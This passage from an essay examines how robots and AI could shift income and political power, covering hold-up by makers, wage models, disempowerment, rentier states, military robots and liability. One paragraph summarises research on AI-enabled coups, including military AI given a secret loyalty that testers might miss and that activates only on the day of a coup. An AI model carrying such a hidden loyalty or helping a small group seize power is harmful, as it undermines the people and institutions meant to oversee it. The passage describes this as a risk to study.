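Farmers who owned their tractors still could not make every repair to them, and a pension fund that receives dividends from robots does not thereby get to decide where they may point their cameras. Power over other people comes mainly from control, which combines the right to direct the robots with the technical ability to make them obey. When one party has the right and another has the ability, the party with the ability usually has the advantage at first. If the maker halts a care home's robots over disputed fees, the home might win in court next year, but its manager will probably pay because forty residents need to get out of bed tomorrow.

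Legal rights still matter, because a maker that expects a court to punish it will be more reluctant to use its control over a robot. Ownership also matters, because the law usually gives a machine's owner the right to direct it, and a large income can buy control. As Emerson's account of dependence implies, controlling robots gives little power over people who can easily do without them.

Makers can reply that competition restrains them, because a firm that mistreats its customers will lose them to a rival. This is partly right, and the hold-up example shows how far. Suppose the home could switch to another maker after fitting out its building, but adapting the doors, chargers and training would cost it some amount, c. Its outside option is then 100 − c, and an equal split of the remaining c gives:

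home's share = (100 − c) + ½ × c = 100 − ½ × c

| Cost of switching | Home's share | Gain after spending 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no useful alternative) | 50 | −10 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 20 | 90 | 30 |
| 0 | 100 | 40 |

The home would invest as long as switching cost less than 80, so even imperfect competition can prevent the worst result. But the maker still takes half of what switching would cost, so it has a reason to make switching expensive, for example by using a charger that fits no other robot.

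Customers could compare contracts before they buy, and makers do compete on some terms. 1X's privacy controls may be an example. But buyers can't easily predict what a maker will charge for software in five years. The US Supreme Court recognised this problem in 1992, in a case about Kodak's photocopiers. Kodak argued that competition from other brands stopped it from overcharging for repairs. The Court held that competition might not prevent this if buyers couldn't foresee the cost of repairs and would find it too expensive to change machines. Deere also had rivals, but according to Mondaq's *Right To Repair Alert*, the complaint alleged that it dominated the market for large farm equipment. Its conduct could therefore be blamed on too little competition rather than on the limits of competition itself. A few companies also make most humanoid robots, so either explanation could apply to them.

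Competition protects the people who choose the robots better than the people who live with them. A maker could offer a care home a discount in return for video of residents being washed and dressed, which would be valuable for training its robots. A rival that refused to collect such video would have to charge more, and the home's manager might choose the cheaper robots.

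## Who gets the income when robots can do the work

Even if every care home fully controlled its robots, care assistants could still lose their wages to the robots. Income from production goes partly to workers and partly to owners of capital, and economists call the owners' part the capital share. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, reports that this share has usually been between 20% and 40% of national income in rich countries. Whether robots raise the capital share depends largely on how easily they can replace workers.

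### When more machines mean a bigger share for their owners

A bath hoist in a care home is useless without an assistant to operate it. A second hoist adds less than the first, and a twentieth adds nothing unless the home hires more people. Such machines complement labour, whereas a robot that could bathe residents unattended would substitute for it. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how readily firms switch between labour and machines. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is about 0.5.

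A production function is a formula for how much output a given amount of capital and labour can produce. In a common version, σ is the same however many machines there are:

output = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is capital and L is labour, each measured relative to today's amount, and a is the weight on capital. In a competitive market, each earns what one more unit of it would add to output. If k is capital per worker relative to today, it follows that:

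capital share = a × k^r ÷ (a × k^r + 1 − a)

Suppose a is one third, so owners start with 33% of income, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If σ is 2, then r is ½ and k^r is 10, so the owners' share rises to 83%. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and k^r is 0.01, so their share falls to about 0.5%. If σ is 1, their share stays at 33%.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage |
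|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times as high | 4 times as high |

In the top row, the number of machines grows a hundredfold, but their owners' total income falls to about 2% of what it was because there are far too few people to operate them. In the bottom row, wages quadruple even though workers' share of income falls from 67% to 17%, so wages can rise while capital's share also rises. Adding machines never reduces wages in this formula. Wages can fall only if something else changes, such as which tasks machines can do.

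Most evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also note that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued instead that capital had long been an easy substitute for labour, so the rich could keep getting richer by saving. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because earlier machines needed people to run them and advanced robots may not. The old estimates can't settle this because they cover only those earlier machines, such as hoists, lathes and office computers.

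### Why people could still find work, and for how much

People might keep working even if robots did everything better. The economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this principle, called comparative advantage, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any task a person can. Highly skilled people may be better than others at every job, but they can't teach at a university and work on an assembly line at the same time, and a capable machine has the same limit.

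Suppose a robot in a care home can help 12 residents out of bed or fold 40 shirts in an hour, while a care assistant can help 3 residents or fold 20 shirts. The robot is four times as fast as the assistant at helping residents but only twice as fast at folding. If she folds shirts for an hour, she frees up half an hour of the robot's time, in which it can help 6 residents. If she helps residents instead, she frees up only a quarter of an hour. As long as the home has too few robots to do all the work, it gains by giving her the laundry.

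The same reasoning limits her pay, because an hour of her folding is worth only half an hour of the robot's time. If the home can rent as many robots as it likes for $0.50 an hour, it won't pay her more than $0.25:

highest wage = hourly cost of the robot ÷ (robot's output per hour ÷ person's output per hour)

A minimum wage of $10 would not help her, because the home would rent another robot instead. Cheap robots would make some things cheaper, so $0.25 might buy more than it does now. But food and housing also need land and energy, and robots could compete with people for both. Comparative advantage gives people something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that wages might not cover what people need to survive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which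 we still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before cars.

The limit on the assistant's pay rises if robots are scarce. If chips or electricity were so short that other firms would pay $40 for an hour of the robot's time, the assistant could earn up to $20, even if the robot cost no more to build. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses the idea that even machines as far above people as people are above ants might find it worthwhile to trade with people, which some see as a reason for peace between the two. But high rents for robots give companies a reason to build more chips and power stations, so a shortage may protect wages only for a while.

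The limit doesn't apply when customers specifically want a person, as when a resident wants to talk to another human being. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call such jobs "nostalgic", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the preference would survive a large difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is convincing for medicine but less so for companionship, where the human being is part of what the customer is paying for. Customers also need money to pay for human companions, so if most income went to robot owners, companions' wages would depend on how much company those owners wanted.

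### If machines could do every task

Korinek and Suh model how wages might change as machines become able to do more work. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine would need. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises each year. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does not make up for neglecting another.

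Automation affects wages in opposite ways in this model. It raises output by using plentiful machines where people were scarce, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks. The first effect dominates early on and the second later, so for a given stock of machines, wages rise and then fall. Eventually workers are no scarcer than machines, and a person earns only what a machine doing the same work earns. That happens when:

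share of tasks automated = capital ÷ (capital + labour)

In Korinek and Suh's example, one unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one worker, and there are ten units of capital per worker. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Labour stops being scarce when machines can do 10/11, or 91%, of tasks. By then wages have collapsed, even though only people can do the other 9%. Workers in such an economy would have little warning, because their pay would rise fastest shortly before it fell.

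They then let people save and build more machines, and simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
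| Sudden burst | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, full automation leaves wages nearly two thirds below their initial level, while the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. The dates for full automation are assumptions, taken from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the scenario with a sudden burst of automation, wages recover because savers build enough machines to make labour scarce again. Even under business as usual, wages peak after about ten years if the model includes a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, and that resource earns a tenth of income.

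One objection is that technology has always created new jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith observes that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines took over old ones. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Somebody who writes instructions for a chatbot still has to decide what she wants, read the result and judge it. A machine with all of those abilities could do a new job as soon as somebody invented it. This answer is strong if machines acquire every human ability, but it is not evidence that they will.

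### Restrepo's cap on the workers' share

Restrepo assumes that AI could do any work, including physical work, with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. The model also implies that workers can't earn more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

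Let H be the computing power needed to reproduce everyone's work and Q the computing power the economy has. Then:

workers' share of income ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)

If Q equals H, workers get at most half of all income. If Q grows to 99 times H, they get at most 1%, although their wages need not have fallen. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can already perform about 10^21 operations a second, compared with 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain, and might reach 10^54 in the very long run. Billions of brains would be a negligible part of that total. He concludes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

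Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as they used to. If they could earn more there than in the wider economy, the economy would be wasting their labour, which a competitive market would not do. The wider economy must therefore pay them at least as much. This applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose heavily. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a worker's pay could drop suddenly when software becomes able to do the last part of her job.

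Restrepo's result can be consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, and his argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers today earn more because they use lorries, tractors and hospitals that other people own. If the owners could make more money by letting robots use this equipment, workers in the zone might have to do without much of it. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to exactly what people would earn with no machines at all, so workers would again be no worse off than workers without machines, but they would earn far less than people do today. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for other finite resources, though he expects AI to help expand supplies of land and energy.

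### How unequal the owners' income could be

A high capital share would not make people very unequal if everybody owned the same amount of capital. Trammell and Patel point out that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Many poorer families have most of their wealth in a house, which would gain little value from automation because houses are not used to make robots or chips.

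Trammell and Patel suggest that if nearly all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even with everyone saving the same proportion and earning the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to rise further still, because rich people save more and can invest in private companies that ordinary savers can't buy into. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing machines for workers who previously had few. If robots could replace those workers, investors would have less reason to send machines there, and poor countries would lose that advantage.

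In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100%. He argues that this would require either machines that substitute perfectly for workers or capital that grows without limit. Investors will keep adding machines indefinitely only if the return always covers the machines' loss of value plus the return savers want for waiting. AI equipment loses value quickly because better equipment replaces it. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, it must earn 33% a year, however much of it already exists. If returns fell below that, investment would only replace old machines, and capital's share might stop at 70% or 80%.

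Korinek and Suh's figures would pass this test. In their model, machines earn 50% a year once they can do all work, so raising depreciation from 10% to 30% would still leave growth at 8%, down from 18%. But the 50% comes from the model's assumptions, not from real machines, and a shortage of land or energy would reduce it. In the same model, a worker whom machines can replace perfectly still earns as much as an equivalent machine, so Albrecht is also too pessimistic in thinking that perfect substitution would make labour worthless.

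He is right that easier substitution alone doesn't drive the workers' share of income to zero. But this offers limited reassurance, because a capital share of 75% would leave workers with a quarter of income instead of roughly two thirds, and families that own no capital would get none of the rest. For this reason, Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily, which Albrecht thinks would reduce wages.

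### What industrial robots did to jobs and wages

Real robots have had smaller effects so far. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* compares changes in jobs and wages across 722 local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some industries adopted industrial robots faster than others, so an area full of car factories was much more exposed than one full of offices. The most exposed areas had not been on a different trend before 1990, and the effect was distinct from that of imports from China and Mexico, which makes it more likely that robots were responsible.

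One more robot per thousand workers reduced the employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%, according to the published estimates reported in MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* (2020). An earlier version of the research gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages. Each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs locally but only 3.3 nationally, because cheaper goods benefited people in other industries and regions. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so these estimates also roughly describe the national effect over those years, which was small, though the effect in Detroit was much larger.

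German workers as a whole fared better. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that new service jobs fully made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced. Workers already in the factories had more stable employment than before. The burden fell mostly on young people entering the labour market, who found fewer factory jobs. Strong unions and job protection may have encouraged German firms to retrain people instead of dismissing them, although the difference between the two countries could have other causes.

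The share of income going to wages and benefits fell in 26 of 30 rich countries between 1990 and 2009, according to *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015), by the labour economist Richard Freeman for IZA World of Labor. Robots probably contributed, since American industries that adopted more of them tended to pay workers a smaller share of the industry's income. But four manufacturing industries used 70% of American robots, so robots are unlikely to explain most of a decline across whole economies.

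Newer robots have had little chance to affect national wages, because humanoids are still few and most do work such as entertainment and research. AI software has spread much faster. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. Chatbots saved users an average of about 3% of their time, but had no significant effect on earnings or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before the much more capable systems of 2026. An average across existing workers could also miss young people who were never hired, the group that bore most of the burden in Germany.

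None of these studies can show what far more capable machines would do, because nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines can do nearly everything. German workers could move into services because industrial robots couldn't do service work, and a robot that could staff a shop or a care home would remove that option. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a long time before any collapse, so rising wages are not evidence for or against a later collapse.

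### Owning the machine that replaces you

Freeman argues that who owns the robots matters more to people's well-being than how fast the technology improves or whose skills it replaces. He imagines a robot that can do your job and earn what you earn. If you owned it, you would keep your income without having to work, but if somebody else owned it, you would be looking for worse-paid work while the owner collected your old pay. He accepts that comparative advantage will leave people some work, but expects the owners to receive most of the benefits.

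His claim depends on robots being substitutes for people. When σ was 0.5 in the earlier example, wages more than doubled and the machines' owners lost nearly all their income. A care assistant whose robot could not work without her might earn a good income without owning any part of it.

The thought experiment also assumes that the robot keeps earning a human wage. If anyone could rent the same model for $0.50 an hour, an assistant who owned one would receive $0.50 an hour, before paying for electricity and repairs. Owning a copy of herself would then be a poor investment. A small stake in many businesses, including those that own whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, energy or land, would protect her better.

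Freeman suggests several ways to spread ownership, including pension funds and mutual funds, but he prefers employee ownership, in which workers hold shares in their own firm or take part of their pay from its profits. He reports that such firms perform better on average because their staff work harder and smarter. That advantage would shrink if robots did most of the work. Shares in the care home might also pay little if competition forced it to pass its cost savings on to residents, or if the robots' maker captured those savings through higher software fees. And if the home failed, its assistants would lose both their jobs and the money they had invested in it.

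Workers would also have to get their shares before their wages fell, because afterwards they would have little money to buy them. Many low-paid care assistants can't save much even now, so most of their shares would have to come from an employer or the state.

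## What happens to political power when human labour is not needed

Care assistants who can't afford shares in robots could still vote for a government that taxes robot owners. But their votes would help only as long as governments had to respond to voters. Some researchers suspect that governments respond partly because they need voters as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that capable robots would end that need.

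### How being needed protects people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make similar arguments, which go roughly like this:

1. States and firms serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and military service.
2. Robots and AI systems could take over the work and the fighting, and taxes on the companies that own them could replace taxes on wages.
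3. States and firms would then lose a reason to serve people, and their other reasons might be too weak.

People could therefore lose influence even if every robot did exactly what its owner told it to do.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the control that people exert on purpose, such as by voting or striking, from the influence they have because they are needed. A government that wants a strong economy has to keep its workers healthy and teach them to read, even if nobody votes for it. A dictator needs officials and police officers, who may carry out his orders slowly if he treats their families badly. Drago and Laine describe the same influence in firms. Technology companies have done their programmers' laundry to keep them from leaving for a competitor.

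Drago and Laine argue that some jobs may disappear even if people still want humans to do them. Most parents would want a human teacher for their children, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them either.

A better objection is that states already look after many people they don't need. An 88-year-old care home resident pays little tax and will never join the army, yet rich countries spend heavily on people like her. But she votes, and so do her working children, who expect to be old one day. Need is clearly not the only thing that protects people, and Drago and Laine also credit Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth, which AI could increase further. The disagreement is about how well these other things would protect people on their own. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this is hard to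 judge because nobody has seen a society that could do without its people.

This could happen even if leaders did not want it. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept human soldiers might fear a neighbour with robots. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If robots stayed as clumsy as they are now, states would go on needing people for a long time.

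### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers use force when people stop cooperating, but they have always needed other people to use it for them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and sent the troops anyway.

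A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose a plot fails if any one of the people it needs refuses to take part, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, whatever the others do:

chance that nobody refuses = 0.99^n, where n is the number of people needed

With 500 people, the plot has less than a 1% chance of avoiding a refusal. With 50 the chance is 61%, and with 5 it is 95%. These figures are only an illustration, because real soldiers watch what their comrades do and a plot can survive some refusals. But replacing most of the 500 with machines that always obey would make the plot much safer for its leader.

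*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could have military AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Someone at the company that builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which testers might miss and which would affect the systems' behaviour only on the day of the coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or attack other people's computers.

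Repression also needs staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers to watch some 16 million people. AI systems could read messages and recognise faces with far fewer people. Acemoglu and colleagues found that automation can make force more attractive to a ruler than concessions, and the smaller staff needed for surveillance may be one reason.

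Engineers could build a robot soldier that refused unlawful orders, and nobody could coerce it by threatening its family. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI will make coups easier, because fewer people would have to agree to one, but software could also restrict what each commander may order. The safety of robot soldiers would therefore depend on whether the people who could rewrite their software can be trusted. If a country bought the robots from a private maker, those people might include the maker's engineers.

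### Armed and police robots in late 2026

Robots are already common in the war in Ukraine, mostly as transport. Ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, such as delivering supplies and evacuating the wounded, according to figures from Ukraine's Brave1 programme cited in Infostart's *Már az ukrán hadszíntéren vannak a humanoid robotok* (2026). Humanoid robots have barely begun to be used. The American start-up Foundation sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February for tests near the fighting, mainly in reconnaissance.

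Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reports a chief executive's forecast that humanoids could go to war as early as 2027. Mike LeBlanc, co-founder of Foundation, which sells humanoids, says they will be able to pick up a rifle or stand behind a heavy machine gun. But in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* he also says that customers have been most excited about using them to maintain aircraft. The US Army is running a contest for humanoids that could scout, stand guard or fight in cities. Follow-on funding may reach only $1.25 million, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Trung Quốc phát triển robot hình người trong quân sự*. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, considers mass-produced "Terminators" a long way off.

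RMF24's *Chiny tworzą armię humanoidalnych robotów. Bezpośredni udział na polu walki* describes a Reuters review of more than a hundred documents, which found that Chinese military interest in humanoid robots grew in 2025 and 2026. Researchers at a Chinese defence university imagined six robots helping soldiers to clear a building room by room, and expected the equipment to be available in five to ten years. They did not specify how the robots should treat civilians. An article in the Chinese army's newspaper discussed letting a robot fire on a person whom a human operator had verified. The state arms company Norinco has shown a humanoid sentry, Fuxi, which an operator can control remotely. Báo Hà Tĩnh quotes a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences who thinks such robots have unsolved problems with movement, perception and intelligence.

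In 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper with a bomb carried by a robot, the first time any police force had used a robot to kill a suspect, according to Har and Lauer (2022) in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*. Most police robots are used only to observe. Dubai's driverless patrol car can recognise wanted faces and number plates and detect street fights, then alert human officers, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*. The US immigration agency ICE plans to spend up to $2 million on Boston Dynamics' Spot robots to inspect dangerous buildings before officers enter. HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας* gives a price of about $75,000 per robot, so that budget would buy at most 26.

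Some of these projects have been short-lived. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) reports at least 21 security-robot systems in the United States over the past decade, a small number for such a large country. According to The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028*, University of Delaware professor Ivan Sun expects police robots to use force one day, but to assist officers rather than replace them.

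A ruler with these machines still needs willing people to steer the robot, approve the target or make the arrest. An operator at a desk can refuse an order just as a soldier in the street can. The danger will grow when one operator can direct a hundred robots. Automation is further along in surveillance, where the Dubai car already does some of the watching that officers used to do, so a government may manage with fewer informers long before it can manage with fewer soldiers.

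### What happened when governments could live on oil

Some governments have had little need to tax their people, though none has yet replaced them with robots. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if much of its government's income is rent, meaning money that comes from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, and takes few people to produce. Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to be poorer or less free than others.

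Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, controlling for factors such as income and Islam. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but crops did not, which fits the theory because farming employs many more people. He proposed three explanations. Oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support with public spending, so fewer people demand a say in government. It also pays for police and soldiers. And a country that grows rich from oil may skip the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy.

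Comparing oil countries with others is difficult because they may differ in ways that nobody has measured. Bad government can also make a country look reliant on oil by ruining its other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid both problems by following each country over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as their income from resources rose.

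Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depended on the period. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars), and in 1949 only four did, so most of those two centuries provide little evidence. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate of those producing over $500 per person.

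Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the oil fields or forced the companies to accept worse terms, which gave them an income that didn't depend on their citizens. The result holds for any starting year between 1982 and 1990, and also when they compare each country only with itself. Something else about those decades may also have contributed, such as the collapse of communism in eastern Europe, where most countries had little oil. But Andersen and Ross's explanation accounts for both the early and the later results, and is the more convincing reading of the data.

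It also suggests that robots would affect governments differently depending on who collected the profits. If robot companies kept most of them, as the oil companies once did, the government would still need taxes, and the companies might gain more power over it than voters had. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, and a steep rise would be a warning sign that governments were becoming less dependent on people.

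Rulers with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and most people stayed extremely poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers spend more on welfare when they feel more threatened. If they are right, a ruler with robot police would be less likely to do what Oman's did, because he would have less to fear.

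### Norway

Norway has plenty of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. Its government invests the oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy this approach, because Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and active newspapers when it found oil.

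That history is encouraging for countries that are already democracies. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, find that a sudden gain in resource income has no effect on a democracy's political system. Drago and Laine report similar research, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but established democracies did not. It seems to matter a great deal whether democracy comes before the windfall, and most of the countries that could afford many robots soon, apart from China, have working elections.

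But Norway has always needed its own people. In Ross's figures, its fuel exports were worth 13% of national income in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Oil provides about 30% of the government's revenue, so most of the rest still comes from people and businesses, and the army conscripts the young. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't come from its people's work, but not what would happen if robots did nearly all the work and the fighting.

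### When owners got the extra seats

American slavery is a different warning, about laws that count people without letting them vote. In 1787 delegates to the US Constitutional Convention had to decide how to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Southern delegates wanted to count enslaved people fully, although no enslaved person could vote. Many northern delegates did not want to count them at all, and the convention agreed to count three fifths of the enslaved population.

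After the 1790 census, Congress gave each state one seat for every 33,000 people counted, ignoring fractions. Applying that rule to the census figures for the six slave states south of Delaware gives:

| How the law counts an enslaved person | Seats for the six states |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 33 |
| As three fifths of a person | 47 |
| As a whole person | 53 |

The clause therefore gave these states 14 extra seats in a House of 105. It insulted the enslaved, but counting them as whole persons would have given their masters even more power. The seats also affected presidential elections, because a state's votes for president depend partly on its seats in the House. Thomas Jefferson beat John Adams by 73 votes to 65 in 1800, and by a common estimate Adams would have won narrowly without the clause.

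Abolition ended the three-fifths rule, so every freed person counted in full towards a southern state's seats in Congress. A constitutional amendment of 1870 then barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Southern states evaded it with literacy tests and poll taxes. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, but it still received seats for its whole black population.

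Counting robots in the same way would give more seats to places with more robots, and more influence to the robots' owners. The effect would be small at first. A House seat now represents about 760,000 people, so all five million of the world's factory robots, counted at three fifths each, would account for about four seats. Giving robots votes would be much more dangerous, because a company can copy software. In a town of 10,000 voters, a company that delivered 10,001 robots could choose the mayor. Robots with interests of their own might deserve some say, but nobody could tell whether a robot's vote was its own as long as its maker could change its opinions with an update.

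A state could openly give the owners of robots more voting power. Prussia did this for its largest taxpayers by sorting voters into three classes according to how much tax they paid and giving each class equal weight. In Essen, the steelmaker Alfred Krupp was for a time the only voter in the top class, so he chose a third of the city council. A government that relied on a few robot companies for most of its revenue might come under pressure to give them similar privileges.

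### Whether votes, property and rivals would be enough

People who no longer work can still vote, and the care home's residents show that a vote can be worth a lot to them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but think they could come to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft and even interpret laws, until neither they nor the voters could understand what the government was doing. Protests would also matter less to a state that didn't need the protesters to go back to work. In the franchise model, rulers share power because they fear a revolution, and robot police would reduce that fear.

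Louisiana shows that a right can stay in the constitution after many people can no longer use it. But white politicians there took the vote from a minority, with the support or indifference of many other voters. Taking it from nearly everyone would be harder, at least while the people staffing the courts and the army would lose their votes too.

Property might protect people better than votes, since Drago and Laine expect money to buy more results than ever once it can buy labour that never tires or resigns. Anyone with land or shares could then live well without working. But many people own almost nothing, and owners could lose influence even as they grew richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. A family's income might double while its share of the economy shrank to almost nothing, leaving others to decide what the economy was for. In a worse case, companies running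 AI systems could outbid people for land and energy. Property also depends on courts and police to enforce it. People who owned a few shares but had no other power would keep them only by permission of the powerful, much like the weak creatures Hume described.

The powerful might also restrain one another. Robot companies compete, parties want each other's seats, and a general may not want an army that obeys only the president. These rivalries would make it harder for any one group to seize power, but they would not necessarily help everyone else. When English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, its most famous protections covered free men and left out the unfree peasants, who were a large part of the population. Rivals have often helped weaker people because they needed their support. Spain and France both offered freedom to enslaved soldiers in Saint-Domingue, which neither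 would have had to do if they had had robot armies.

Kulveit and colleagues add that governments, markets and culture can corrupt one another as easily as correct one another. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. Competition between countries could also push each to automate faster. Rivalry between political parties is more useful to ordinary people, because a party needs their votes to govern even if nobody needs their work. That protection lasts only as long as governments that lose elections have to leave office, and a government could more easily refuse to leave if its soldiers were robots that it alone controlled.

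## Who pays when a robot does harm: liable owners or electronic persons

Courts can restrain the makers and owners of robots by making them pay for the harm their machines do. A robot can't owe anyone money, because the law treats it as a thing. Alexander and colleagues find that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on their status. When a robot hurts somebody, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible, as they do when a dog bites or a boiler explodes, and if they find none, the victim bears the loss.

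### A resident breaks her hip

Suppose one of the care home's robots drops a resident while lifting her from her chair, and she breaks her hip. The legal rule she relies on determines what she has to prove.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. She could win against the home if its manager had ignored a warning light for a week, or against the maker if its engineers had skipped an obvious test. But she has to show what they did wrong and that it caused her fall.

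Under strict liability, a person can owe compensation for harm even if nobody was careless. Someone who keeps a tiger usually has to pay if it mauls a visitor, however good the cage was. If legislators put robots in the same category, the home would owe the resident compensation simply because its robot injured her. Most legal systems have no general rule of this kind for robots.

Product liability is a narrower kind of strict liability. It applies mainly to makers, and only if the product had a defect. The resident would have to show that the robot was less safe than people can reasonably expect, but not that anyone had been careless.

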